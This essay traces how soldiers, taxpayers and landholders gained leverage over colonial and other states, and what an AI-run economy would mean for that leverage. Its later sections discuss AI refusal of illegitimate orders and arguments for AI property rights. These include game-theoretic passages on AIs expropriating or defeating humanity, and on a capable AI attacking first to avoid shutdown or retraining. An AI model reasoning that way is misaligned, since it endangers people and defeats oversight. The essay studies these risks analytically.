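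Copland roughly tests the theory by asking whether British rule could have survived if all its Indian soldiers had deserted, its contractors had stopped supplying it or a large part of the peasantry had refused to pay the land tax. It probably could not have, but Copland also thinks there was never much chance of any of this happening. The government had some 200,000 police and kept about fifty army battalions ready to put down unrest. Anyone who defied it risked a beating, a fine or prison. Indians were also divided, and when one community moved closer to the British, its rivals moved further away. Together, Indians had enormous leverage, but no single clerk or constable could use it, and each had a salary to lose.

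In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues suggest that Robinson's account may be partly a truism and that it pays too much attention to bargains between elites. They also stress that cooperation and violence went together, since colonial states usually turned to force when cooperation failed.

A chief who could not be replaced had a say, but the villagers under him did not necessarily get one. Richens finds that African countries where European administration had been thinnest grew more slowly after independence. Richens's explanation is that indirect rule made Africans compete with one another for land and office, which left the poorest and worst connected less secure. The finding is a correlation across 33 colonies, and older differences between African societies could explain some of it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a government that depends on some of its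 subjects will treat the rest well.

### Indian soldiers and the promise of self-government

Soldiers were the intermediaries Britain most needed to keep. The revolt of 1857 began as a mutiny in the Bengal army, and afterwards Britain kept at least one British soldier in India for every two or three Indian ones. In 1914 the Indian Army had 159,134 Indian troops and 2,333 British officers, or one officer for every 68 Indians, according to *Military Planning and Wartime Recruitment (India)* (Omissi, 2021), though about 75,000 men of the regular British army were stationed nearby.

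The viceroy took India into the First World War without consulting any Indian political leader, as 1914-1918-Online's *Responses to the War (India)* (2014) describes. Over the next four years Britain drew about 1.5 million soldiers and labourers from India. In March 1917 the Indian government took on £100 million of Britain's war costs, and in return London let it raise the duty on imported cotton cloth, which infuriated Lancashire. In August the British cabinet agreed that Indians could hold the same officers' commissions as Britons, and on the 20th Edwin Montagu, the minister responsible for India, promised Parliament "the gradual development of self-governing institutions".

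Banglapedia's *Montagu-Chelmsford Report* attributes Montagu's declaration to India's war services, nationalist pressure and a 1916 pact between the Congress party and the Muslim League. There is no good way to separate these causes. The timing suggests that the war mattered, but most recruits were farmers' sons who had enlisted for the pay and had not asked for self-government. The politicians who had asked for it were mostly lawyers, and few had served. The Spectator (1917) wrote that the declaration merely expressed "the spirit of our rule for many years past".

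The reforms that followed were meagre. Outlook India's *Bring Out The Broom* recounts that elected Indians gained some power in the provinces, but not over finance or security, and none in the central government. The government also extended its wartime powers of detention through the Rowlatt Act. In April 1919 troops under a British general fired without warning on a peaceful political meeting in Amritsar, in the Punjab. The official count was 379 dead. The Punjab had supplied more soldiers for the war than any other province, but by then the war was over and Britain needed far fewer recruits.

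In 1939 another viceroy declared war without consulting Indian leaders, and the Congress ministries that governed most of the provinces resigned. Britain carried on without them until early 1942, when Japan captured Singapore and then Rangoon, the capital of neighbouring Burma. In March the cabinet sent Stafford Cripps to Delhi with an offer of dominion status, the self-government that Canada and Australia had, as soon as the war ended. Congress refused, partly because Britain would keep control of defence until then and partly because provinces could opt out of the new state. In August it called on the British to leave at once. The government arrested the entire Congress leadership and put down the riots and sabotage that followed.

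Recruitment barely suffered. More than two million Indians had joined up by 1945, all of them volunteers, many because the army offered regular meals and a wage. Congress could not withhold soldiers because it did not control them. Britain made the Cripps offer more because Japan might invade and it wanted a quiet country behind the front than because it was short of men. But it could not easily take the offer back, and after the war the main questions about independence were when it would come and who would take power.

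The sailors' mutiny of February 1946 fits Robinson's theory less well than it first seems to. On 18 February, junior sailors at the Royal Indian Navy's signal school in Bombay refused duty, shouted political slogans and demanded to hear from a political leader. The next day the mutiny spread to a barracks and to ships in the harbour, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament (Hansard, 1946). Thousands of people took to the streets to support the sailors, but the mutiny was over within days. Nine sailors and an officer died, according to *Indian Naval Mutiny*, a newspaper report of January 1947. Kapoor (2021) describes how Congress leaders talked the sailors into surrendering without winning any of their demands. Congress expected to govern India soon and would need a navy that obeyed orders.

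Attlee's cabinet had decided in January 1946, before the mutiny, to send three ministers to India to negotiate a transfer of power, though the government announced this only on the mutiny's second day. British commanders were already worried about the army, and had let off three officers convicted of fighting for Japan with the Indian National Army because punishing them might have provoked the troops. By then Indians also held about half the posts in the Indian Civil Service. That year the viceroy, Lord Wavell, advised London that it could not count on governing India beyond the spring of 1948. Apart from some sailors for a few days, the intermediaries had not withdrawn their cooperation. Britain left partly because it expected that they would, and partly because it no longer had the British troops and money to hold India by force.

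### Citizenship for the Four Communes

Senegal is a clearer case of service traded for rights. African inhabitants of four coastal towns, the Four Communes, had voted for a deputy to the French parliament since 1848, with interruptions. French courts and officials disputed whether Muslims who kept their own family law were citizens. In 1914 the voters elected Blaise Diagne, the first black African to sit in that parliament. A few months later, France needed soldiers for the First World War.

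Diagne offered soldiers on the condition that men from the communes serve in the regular army, on the same terms as Frenchmen, and not in the separate colonial regiments. Parliament agreed in October 1915. Diagne then argued that anyone with a citizen's duties must be a citizen, and a law of September 1916 declared the people of the communes and their descendants citizens.

France raised most of its West African soldiers in the interior, where people were subjects without a vote. Officials gave each district a quota and chiefs filled it, often with men from families too weak to object. In 1918 the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, sent Diagne to find more. Diagne promised tax exemptions for soldiers' families and easier citizenship for men who won medals, and he recruited about 63,000 men. Very few of them ever became citizens, and the rest of the population did not gain citizenship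 until 1946.

France needed both groups equally badly, but the townsmen already had votes and a deputy who could demand terms before anyone enlisted. The men of the interior had neither, so the army could take them by force, much as planters had taken labourers. After the fighting, soldiers found it hard to get what France still owed them. In December 1944, at Thiaroye near Dakar, African soldiers whom the Allies had freed from German prison camps demanded their back pay, and French troops shot and killed at least 35 of them. France later froze the pensions of its former African soldiers while those of French veterans rose, and it did not fully equalise them until the 2010s.

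### Mass armies and the vote

Independent countries show a similar pattern. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918, and to soldiers and sailors from the age of 19. Canada first let women vote in national elections in 1917, starting with military nurses and soldiers' female relatives. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, according to *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on how automation might affect democracy.

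In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni proposed that a ruler can motivate people to fight hard by giving them the vote. Soldiers have no reason to believe a mere promise of a share of the country's wealth after victory, because the ruler can keep everything once the enemy has gone. The vote makes the promise credible by letting the soldiers, or their families, choose a government that will pay.

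The theory does not fit every case. Prussia conscripted its men throughout the nineteenth century but gave the votes of the rich much more weight than those of the poor until 1918. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and remained an autocracy. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without having fought in a war. Von Knebel's review covers mainly countries where the rulers chose to share power and largely leaves out revolutions, so it may overstate the role of rulers' calculations. It acknowledges that democracies are few and young, which makes any theory about them hard to test.

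*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to link the size of armies to changes in technology. Armies grew enormously once railways could carry and feed them. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and guided bombs could destroy distant targets and large numbers of soldiers became less useful. The paper finds little evidence that armies jumped in size at the French Revolution, which is usually credited with creating mass armies by giving ordinary people a reason to fight.

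The mass army may have helped to bring the vote, but its decline has not so far taken the vote away. Citizens still vote in the United States, which stopped drafting men in 1973, in Britain, which discharged its last conscripts in 1963, and in France, which ended compulsory service in 2001. Like pensioners, they kept their say after one reason for it had gone, but their governments still needed the population's work and taxes. The need for soldiers had not disappeared for good either, since Lithuania and Sweden have brought back conscription out of fear of Russia.

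### Taxpayers who can leave

Wars need money as well as soldiers, and von Knebel mentions a second exchange in which citizens accept higher taxes and demand the vote in return. But paying taxes is not enough by itself to win the vote. In colonial Kenya, Africans paid a large part of the direct taxes through a charge on each hut or adult man. White settlers began electing members of the legislative council in 1920, but no African sat on it until 1944.

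Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers bargain with taxpayers who can move or hide what they own and simply collect from the rest. They traced the early growth of parliaments partly to kings who wanted to tax trade and movable goods, which required the owners' cooperation in a way that taxing land did not.

Suppose a king sets a tax of 40 per cent. A farmer with a field worth 100 pays 40 because he can't move or hide the field. A merchant with cloth worth 100 ships 75 abroad or hides it and declares the other 25, so the king gets 10. The merchant might declare everything at a rate of 20 per cent if merchants had a say in how the king spent the money, for instance on ships to fight pirates. The king would then get 20 from the merchant instead of 10. The same offer to the farmer would cut the king's revenue from 40 to 20, so he would make it only to the merchant.

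Colonial officials could easily count huts, heads and fields, as in Kenya. But people could leave, and large numbers moved from French-ruled Upper Volta and Ivory Coast to the neighbouring British Gold Coast to escape taxes, forced labour and army recruiters. Leaving improved their own lives and deprived France of workers and revenue, but it did not give the people who stayed behind a vote.

AI reverses the positions in the king's bargain, because its owners can move much of what they own, while most people cannot easily move their houses or their lives. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that multinational AI companies can assign their software and other intangible property to affiliates in low-tax countries. Bates and Lien's argument implies that governments would then consult the companies. Carvalho adds that AI companies might be able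 to use withholding against a country, in the equivalent of a national strike, by cutting off its access to systems it could no longer run without.

Irwin and colleagues also set out a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most that a state can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, the ceiling is about 46 per cent of GDP. It falls to 9.5 per cent when workers receive a tenth of income and to 1 per cent when they receive a hundredth, so a tax on wages could no longer pay for a modern state.

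The proposed remedy is a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to bill customers for using their models. A 10 per cent tax would bring the government 10 cents on a $1 bill. The government would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters or data centres. The firms that run the computers would check the AI companies' figures. Countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue, which is probably the proposal's greatest merit.

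The tax would do less for taxpayers' leverage. It applies only to final consumption, so it would raise little from AI systems that mostly trade with one another, and the proposal explicitly leaves aside an economy in which AI is the main consumer as well as the main producer. Even before AI becomes the main consumer, people without wages might pay for AI services out of public benefits. If a government pays out 100 in benefits and people spend it all on AI, a 10 per cent tax returns at most 10 of that money to the government. People would appear in the accounts as taxpayers, but the state would have no reason to fear losing the income from them. It would then be close to a rentier state, which is why Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes while they still have a reason to.

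### Administration and war without people

Colonial clerks were useful because they were cheap, spoke the language and knew who owned which field. AI systems can translate, keep land records, assess taxes and read every complaint in every village at once. Von Knebel expects this to help autocrats in particular. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre. This was one of dictatorship's great weaknesses compared with democracy, and AI may remove it.

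A chief's authority is harder to copy than a clerk's skills. Colonial officials had to look for arrangements that people would accept, because a chief whom nobody respected could not get much done. Once they had agreed to rule by custom, they were bound by it, and Richens notes that this frustrated their attempts to let individuals buy and sell land. An AI administration might also find it easier to govern through people whom others trusted, but it would not depend on them if it could cut off the income of anyone who disobeyed.

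In the no-need case, there might be very little to administer. Colonial governments needed local officials because they wanted villagers' taxes, crops and labour. An AI-run economy that wanted none of these would have no reason to post anyone in a village, except perhaps to keep people away from its power lines. The human-run sector might then govern itself quite freely, but it would have no say over the AI-run economy.

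Armies are further from doing without people than offices are. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace everyone in defence in the near term, but expects them to reduce how many people a government needs. The war in Ukraine fits that view. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties, but both sides were still short of infantry to hold ground and needed thousands more people to build, repair and fly the drones. Governments also keep people involved by choice. The US defence department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it does not require a person to approve every shot.

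A government can need some people to fight its wars without needing the population as a whole. A conscript army of half a million draws on half a million families, so a government that mistreats those families has to worry about the army's loyalty. A government that relied on drones could instead choose a few thousand operators and engineers for their loyalty and pay them well. They would have the kind of leverage that India's princes had, and could use it solely for their own benefit. Von Knebel concludes that granting the vote in return for conscription would become obsolete, but suggests that citizens who fund wars through their taxes might still be able to restrain their governments. If AI profits funded the wars instead, citizens would lose that means of restraint too.

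### When nobody has to obey

Soldiers and officials can also resist orders. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd, rig an election or round up opponents needs many people to carry out the plan, and any of them may refuse, leak it, stall or shoot over the crowd's heads. A sensible ruler who expects this may not give the order at all. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

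Colonial history shows that this check is unreliable. In April 1930, during protests in Peshawar, in what is now Pakistan, two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against an unarmed crowd. Courts martial sent many of them to prison, one for life. Soldiers had obeyed at Amritsar eleven years earlier, and they also obeyed in the shootings on the Copperbelt and at Thiès. Colonial armies preferred to recruit from a few favoured communities and to post men away from home, because a soldier is more likely to shoot at strangers. The Garhwalis were Hindus from the Himalayas facing a mostly Muslim crowd, so their refusal particularly alarmed the government.

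Replacing the soldiers with obedient machines would remove the check entirely, though machines that could refuse orders might preserve it. Anthropic adopts this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed the help of soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and that AI could make this help unnecessary. Claude is therefore supposed to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to shoot peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

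Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a legal version of the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break important laws whoever gives the order, and they warn against "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for their masters without fear of prison. The agents would have legal duties without the rights of a person. O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar governments from using agents without this safeguard in roles where abuse would be most dangerous. Requiring agents to follow the law has an advantage over relying on each model's conscience, because legislators and courts settle what the law is and outsiders can test whether a system follows it.

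Refusal by machines would work differently from refusal by people. Suppose each of 50 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one refuses is then 92 per cent. If 50 drones run copies of the same model and all refuse or obey together, the chance that any refuses is only 5 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the example overstates the contrast, but it shows how much would depend on how one model was trained. This could also work in the public's favour, because a model that reliably refused would stop the whole force at once, which the Garhwalis could not do.

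Whoever controls the training is therefore in a strong position. Under its constitution, Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not deceive its legitimate overseers or resist being corrected or shut down by them. This is reasonable, because nobody can yet be sure that an AI system's judgement deserves more trust than theirs. But it also means that refusal holds only as long as the people with access to the model want it to. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it doesn't fully apply to some of its specialised ones. A government that wanted a model without such scruples could train its own or buy one from a company that left them out.

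Human refusal has already moved military work from one company to others. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies continued the work.

An AI system could also be deceived. A commander might tell it that a crowd is armed, or split an unlawful operation into harmless-looking tasks and give them to different systems. Human officials are deceived in these ways too, but they may hear what is happening from friends and family in the city.

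The law itself is the biggest difficulty for a group that has already lost its say. The Rowlatt Act, Kenya's hut tax and the rules that kept Africans off Kenya's legislative council were all law. A perfectly law-abiding machine would have enforced them, probably with fewer mistakes than the colonial police. Law-following AI could stop a president from cancelling an election in a country that still holds them, but it would not give a vote to people whom the law had left without one. If those people broke the law to demand a vote, the machines would enforce the law against them.

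## Land and property title

Laws sometimes protected people who had no part in making them, and land law did so more often than most. Several peoples who had lost control of their countries won land or money in court generations later because judges accepted that they might still hold title, a legally recognised claim to own the land.

Land is more dangerous to own than labour, however. A mining company needs its miners to get copper, but it can drive away the farmers who live above the ore and still have the ore, with nobody left to object. Owning land therefore doesn't give people the leverage that strikers have. They gain some only when a buyer cannot safely use the land without their signature.

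### Colonies that wanted the land without the people

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe based his theory of colonialism on the difference between colonies that lived off local people's work, like the Dutch one on Java, and colonies that wanted territory for settlers, where the people already living there were in the way. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) called the result of wanting territory a logic of elimination, under which settlers dissolve native societies and build a new society on the land. This sometimes led to genocide, but Wolfe distinguished the two because settlers could also get rid of a people by moving them, taking their children or absorbing them into the majority.

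The American South had both kinds of colonialism at once. In the 1830s the United States removed about 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws to make room for cotton, and planters brought in hundreds of thousands of enslaved black people to grow it. As Wolfe (2013) points out in *The Settler Complex*, slaveholders had a reason to keep enslaved people alive, and the enslaved population kept growing after slave imports ended in 1808, but nobody had a similar reason to preserve the Cherokees.

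Settlers usually tried first to make native people work for them, but soon gave up, partly because disease killed so many and partly because people who know the country and have relatives nearby can easily escape. Wolfe notes that natives' supposed unfitness for work disappeared once they were shipped elsewhere. Settlers in Fiji dismissed Fijians as hopeless workers and brought in South Asians to replace them, while sugar planters in Queensland used Fijians to avoid depending on local Aboriginal people. Settlers generally brought their workforce with them, with exceptions such as silver mining in the Andes, cattle ranching in Australia and, for a time, the North American fur trade. In the no-need case, an AI-run economy would bring its own workforce more completely than any settlers did.

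Historians have criticised the distinction for being too neat. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, argues that labour and settler colonialism overlapped so widely that an event or period in one can look just like the other. The theory's followers also tend to count only places where settlers became a majority and won independence, such as Australia and the United States. Leaving out the colonies where settlers failed makes elimination look more certain than it was. Scholars of indigenous history add that the theory's followers mistake what settlers intended for what happened, and give native people too little credit for surviving.

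The motives for taking land and obtaining labour overlapped heavily in Kenya and South Africa, where settlers took land partly so that Africans would have to work for them. Africans there remained a majority and their employers depended on them, so they could later strike and could hope to outvote the settlers. Aboriginal Australians had become a small minority and could do neither with much effect. In the no-need case, there is no labour motive for taking land, so Wolfe's theory fits an AI-run economy of this kind better than it fits many of the colonies he wrote about.

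### How old claims became worth paying for

The largest land-claims settlement was in Alaska. The United States bought the territory from Russia in 1867 without deciding what its native inhabitants owned. Statehood in 1959 gave Alaska the right to choose more than 100 million acres of federal land, and native villages responded by claiming most of the state. In 1966 the interior secretary, Stewart Udall, began holding up the transfers until Congress dealt with the claims. Two years later, oil companies found North America's biggest oilfield at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast, and planned an 800-mile pipeline to a port in the south. In April 1970 a federal judge stopped the government from issuing a permit for a construction road across land that one small village, Stevens Village, claimed.

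Oil companies now joined the villages in asking Congress for a settlement. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of December 1971 gave native people 44 million acres, about an eighth of the state, and $962.5 million, more than half of it from future mineral revenues. The land and money went to new corporations whose shareholders were the roughly 80,000 Alaska Natives alive at the time. In return, the act cancelled every remaining native claim, including old hunting and fishing rights. The money came to about $3 for each acre they gave up.

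The Supreme Court had ruled in 1955 that the government owed nothing for taking land that Indians occupied, unless Congress had recognised their title. So Congress could probably have cancelled the claims without paying compensation. But that would have invited more lawsuits and an ugly political fight while the oil stayed in the ground. The pipeline eventually cost about $8 billion. A company about to spend that much should be willing to pay up to $800 million to remove a one in ten chance that a judge will make the investment worthless, but nothing if no judge could stop the project.

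The Nisga'a people of British Columbia, Canada, sued for recognition of their land title and lost in the Supreme Court in *Calder* (1973). Six of the seven judges accepted that native title had existed when the colonists came, but three of them thought the Nisga'a still had it and three thought the colonial government had ended it. The seventh judge rejected the case because the Nisga'a had not obtained permission to sue the Crown. The federal government, which had refused to discuss such claims in 1969, concluded that it might lose the next case and offered to negotiate. The Nisga'a got a treaty in 2000, with about 2,000 square kilometres of land and C$190 million.

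The Cree and Inuit of northern Quebec settled much sooner because the province wanted to build on their land. It had begun a huge hydroelectric project near James Bay without consulting them. In November 1973 a judge ordered the work to stop. An appeal court let it restart within a week, but the claim was still unresolved, and in 1975 the province and the federal government agreed to pay C$225 million and to guarantee hunting rights over a large area.

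Australia took longer to recognise native title. Its courts had treated the continent as land that belonged to nobody when the British arrived. Eddie Mabo and other Torres Strait Islanders challenged this in 1982. Queensland's parliament passed a law in 1985 to abolish whatever rights they might have, without compensation, but the High Court struck it down by four votes to three because it broke the federal ban on racial discrimination. The court then held in *Mabo* (1992) that native title had survived colonisation wherever governments had not ended it.

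After the *Mabo* decision, mining companies faced the risk that leases governments had granted since the discrimination law of 1975 were invalid. The Native Title Act of 1993 confirmed the leases and gave native owners a right to negotiate over new mines, though not to refuse them. Claimants also had to prove an unbroken connection with their land, which was harder the more thoroughly settlers had driven them out. According to Schayegh, Wolfe developed his idea of a lasting logic of elimination in response to *Mabo*, because he thought the decision tied Aboriginal people more tightly to a settler legal order.

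In each country, courts could issue orders that the government would obey, so governments took even a lost or unfinished case seriously. The size and speed of the settlement depended on whether anyone needed clean title, meaning ownership that no rival claimant could later challenge in court. The oil companies and Quebec's dam builders needed it quickly, so the people claiming the land they wanted to use got deals within a few years. Nobody was in a similar hurry for title to the Nisga'a's valley, and the Nisga'a waited 27 years for a settlement.

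By then these peoples also had a political voice. Alaska Natives were almost a fifth of the state's population and had votes and seats in its legislature. Schayegh attributes the wider run of successes to growing indigenous populations, migration to cities, where people joined unions and universities, and governments that cared about their reputation. Two Aboriginal petitions to the United Nations in 1970 worried the Australian government, while Latin America's military dictatorships mostly ignored such pressure. For a century or more before that, these peoples had occupied the same land and had much the same moral claim to it, but the claim had brought them very little.

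### The Chagos Islands

The Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, come close to a pure case of a modern sector that needed land but not the people living on it. Until the 1960s the islanders, most of them descendants of enslaved Africans, worked on coconut plantations. Britain and the United States wanted the largest island, Diego Garcia, for a military base. In 1965 Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius and paid Mauritius £3 million in return, according to Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026). It then removed the whole population, as many as 2,000 people according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). About 2,500 people, mostly Americans, now staff the base.

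The islanders sued, and in 2000 the High Court in London ruled that their removal had been unlawful. The government accepted that they could return to the outer islands, but in 2004 it banned them again by royal prerogative, a power to make law in the monarch's name without a vote in Parliament. The new order declared that "no person has the right of abode in the Territory". Britain's highest court upheld the order in 2008 by three votes to two.

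Mauritius had more success, because it was a state. A UK government memorandum (2025) confirms that Britain promised in 1965 to return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised Britain to give them up as soon as possible, and most of the world's governments voted in support. The opinion did not bind Britain, but it put the legal basis of the base in doubt. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty that would give Mauritius the islands and lease Diego Garcia back for 99 years. The Library of Congress (2025) puts the average cost at £101 million a year, with a total present value of £3.4 billion.

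The deal then collapsed for reasons that had little to do with the islanders or Mauritius. President Donald Trump, whose administration had welcomed the treaty, called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" in January 2026, during a quarrel with European governments over Greenland. Britain's bill to ratify the treaty ran out of time in May. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain could not go ahead without American support. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that Mauritius gave up its leverage by promising all along that the base could stay. The war with Iran has also made Diego Garcia more valuable to Washington, because it is farther from Iranian missiles than the American bases in the Gulf are.

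At a Commonwealth summit in early November, British prime minister Andy Burnham and his Mauritian counterpart promised a joint plan by December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). Burnham afterwards spoke of a "recast" of the deal, as Le Mauricien's *Andy Burnham parle de Recast de l'accord sur Diego* (2026) reports. Mauritius may have a better chance later, because the US-British agreements on the base expire in 2036.

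The islanders have gone back to court themselves. Some oppose the treaty because two governments negotiated over their home without them. Two claims against it failed at the first stage in the High Court, where the judge said the government had delivered a "clear knockout blow" to every argument (Solicitors Journal, *Pompe and Mandarin v Secretary of State*). In early 2026 four Chagossians landed without a permit on an island more than 130 miles from the base. Officials ordered them to leave within two days of their arrival (No5, *Chagossian claimants successful in their judicial review claim before the Supreme Court*, 2026). On 31 March the territory's own Supreme Court cancelled the removal orders and struck down the rule that denied anyone a right to live there. Cormacain (2026), in *Mandarin*, defends the judgment and calls the 2004 order a colonial anachronism. The case then went to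 the territory's court of appeal, which sat for three days in July and set 12 November for its decision (allAfrica, *L'heure de vérité pour les quatre Chagossiens de l'île du Coin*, 2026).

Diego Garcia differs from Alaska mostly in timing. In 1970 the oil companies had not yet built their pipeline and could not start without a permit. The Diego Garcia base has been running for half a century, and uncertainty over who owns the island has not stopped bombers from taking off. Someone who already occupies land values clean title much less than someone who has yet to build on it. People who want to use title against an AI-run economy probably need to do so before the power stations and data centres are built.

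### What an AI-run economy would need from the land

Even an economy that didn't need people would need land for its machines, energy to run them and minerals to build them. At first the amounts would be small. Solar farms produce about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so supplying the world's current electricity would take about 350,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany. But if electricity use doubled every five years, then after nine doublings, or 45 years, solar farms would need more than all the dry land on Earth. Nuclear power, panels at sea or in orbit and more efficient chips could delay this for a long time, but any economy that keeps growing on Earth will eventually compete with people for farmland.

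The gap in value would be large well before then. A hectare of wheat brings in about $700 a year at ordinary yields and prices. The same hectare under solar panels would produce electricity worth about $26,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of the panels. A farmer with secure title could lease out the land and live far better, but if the title is insecure, that extra value gives someone else a reason to take the farm.

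Many people in the United States have already faced a small version of this conflict over data centres, and opponents have won more often than the companies expected. The research project Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it blocked or delayed $98 billion. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local protests, four times as many as the year before. Those 25 would have needed 4.7 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the average power that all American data centres used in 2023. Companies had plans for data centres that would need many times as much.

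Some votes against large data centres have not stopped them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would then have received city water. The developer redesigned the cooling to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted for the first statewide pause on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

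In Prince William County, Virginia, many owners wanted to sell their homes for a 2,100-acre data centre complex, but their neighbours objected. A judge cancelled the county's approval in August 2025 because officials had not given proper notice of the public hearing, and an appeal court agreed in 2026. The opponents already had a say through planning law, local elections and courts that could overrule a county, and owning the land had little to do with the outcome. A company that meets this sort of resistance can also look for a poorer or friendlier place, and it needs approval from only one.

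### Why AIs might respect human property

Most people's claims to land and savings rest on courts and registries that people now run. If AI systems came to run these institutions, they might still have reasons of their own to leave human property alone. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues for this in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property so that they have something to lose if the system breaks down. The argument applies even if people are no longer useful and live entirely on rents and dividends.

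Guive Assadi argues that the other 49 American states do not vote to take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, because everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop investing. The states could amend the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. In the same way, if there are many kinds of AI with different abilities, the weaker ones should worry when the stronger ones propose robbing humans. Every AI can also expect newer models to make it obsolete someday. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi adds that a rule against supporting those who don't work is bad for anyone who plans to retire.

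A little arithmetic shows how much fear this takes. Suppose humans own a share h of all property, and the AIs would divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. Suppose also that doing so creates a chance p that any given AI will later lose everything in the same way. For each unit it owns now, the AI can then expect to have

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − h)

This is less than 1 whenever p is greater than h. If humans own 5 per cent of everything, an AI is better off leaving them alone as long as robbing them would add more than a 5 per cent chance of being robbed itself. If they own 1 per cent, the added chance only has to exceed 1 per cent. So people would not necessarily become less safe as their share of the world's wealth shrank, because there would also be less to steal. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to investment, both of which strengthen Assadi's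 case. But the argument depends on whether the AIs believe that robbing humans makes robbing AIs more likely.

Assadi names three situations in which AIs would not respect people's property rights. The first is a single AI far stronger than everyone else, which would have nobody to fear. Assadi thinks a sudden leap to such an AI is unlikely, with a 5 to 10 per cent chance of the runaway software improvement that could produce it. The second is almost perfect coordination among AIs, which would let them keep the peace among themselves without property rights. This also seems doubtful, since even very rational parties hide information and break promises. The third is a rule that only AIs can own things. Assadi expects alliances that mix AIs and people, and sees no particular reason for the line between owners and non-owners to separate the two. Even so, Assadi puts the risk of human extinction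 or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raises the further problem that one theft may set off others. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to expropriate people. With 200 AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would start is 63 per cent. Assadi replies that the others might stop it to protect the system, as the United States should have stopped settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

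### The argument from trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar proposal by another route. They start from the fact that a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect that have a reason to attack before it does. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that people and AIs could make billions of small deals enforceable in court. Together, these deals would make peace more valuable than victory.

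Suppose the AIs could gain 60 once by defeating humanity, or 5 a year by trading with it. If they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the trade is worth 100 to them and they keep the peace. If the gain from trade falls to 1 a year, the trade is worth only 20, and they gain more from war. In the no-need case, the trade is worth nothing. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their argument depends on people having something to sell. They expect comparative advantage to keep human work worth buying for longer than many people think, but that gives people a wage without giving the AIs much to lose by going to war.

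Another part of their paper gives a reason to doubt that human property would be secure in the long run. They reject protecting AIs mainly through a right not to be shut down, because such a right only takes from one side to give to the other, and because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI improved. A human's right to keep a wheat field that an AI-run economy could use better would have the same weaknesses. The stronger side would lose something by honouring that right and gain nothing, unless Assadi is right that breaking it would frighten the other owners.

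### Whether settlers feared they would be next

Settler colonies are a good test of that fear, because settlers cared intensely about their own property while taking other people's. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Indians could sell their land only to the government, so a settler who had bought land directly from them did not own it. This made settlers' titles more secure, since they all now traced back to a government grant. In 1832 Georgia began giving away Cherokee land in a lottery open to white citizens, and the winners do not seem to have worried that the state would later take their land too.

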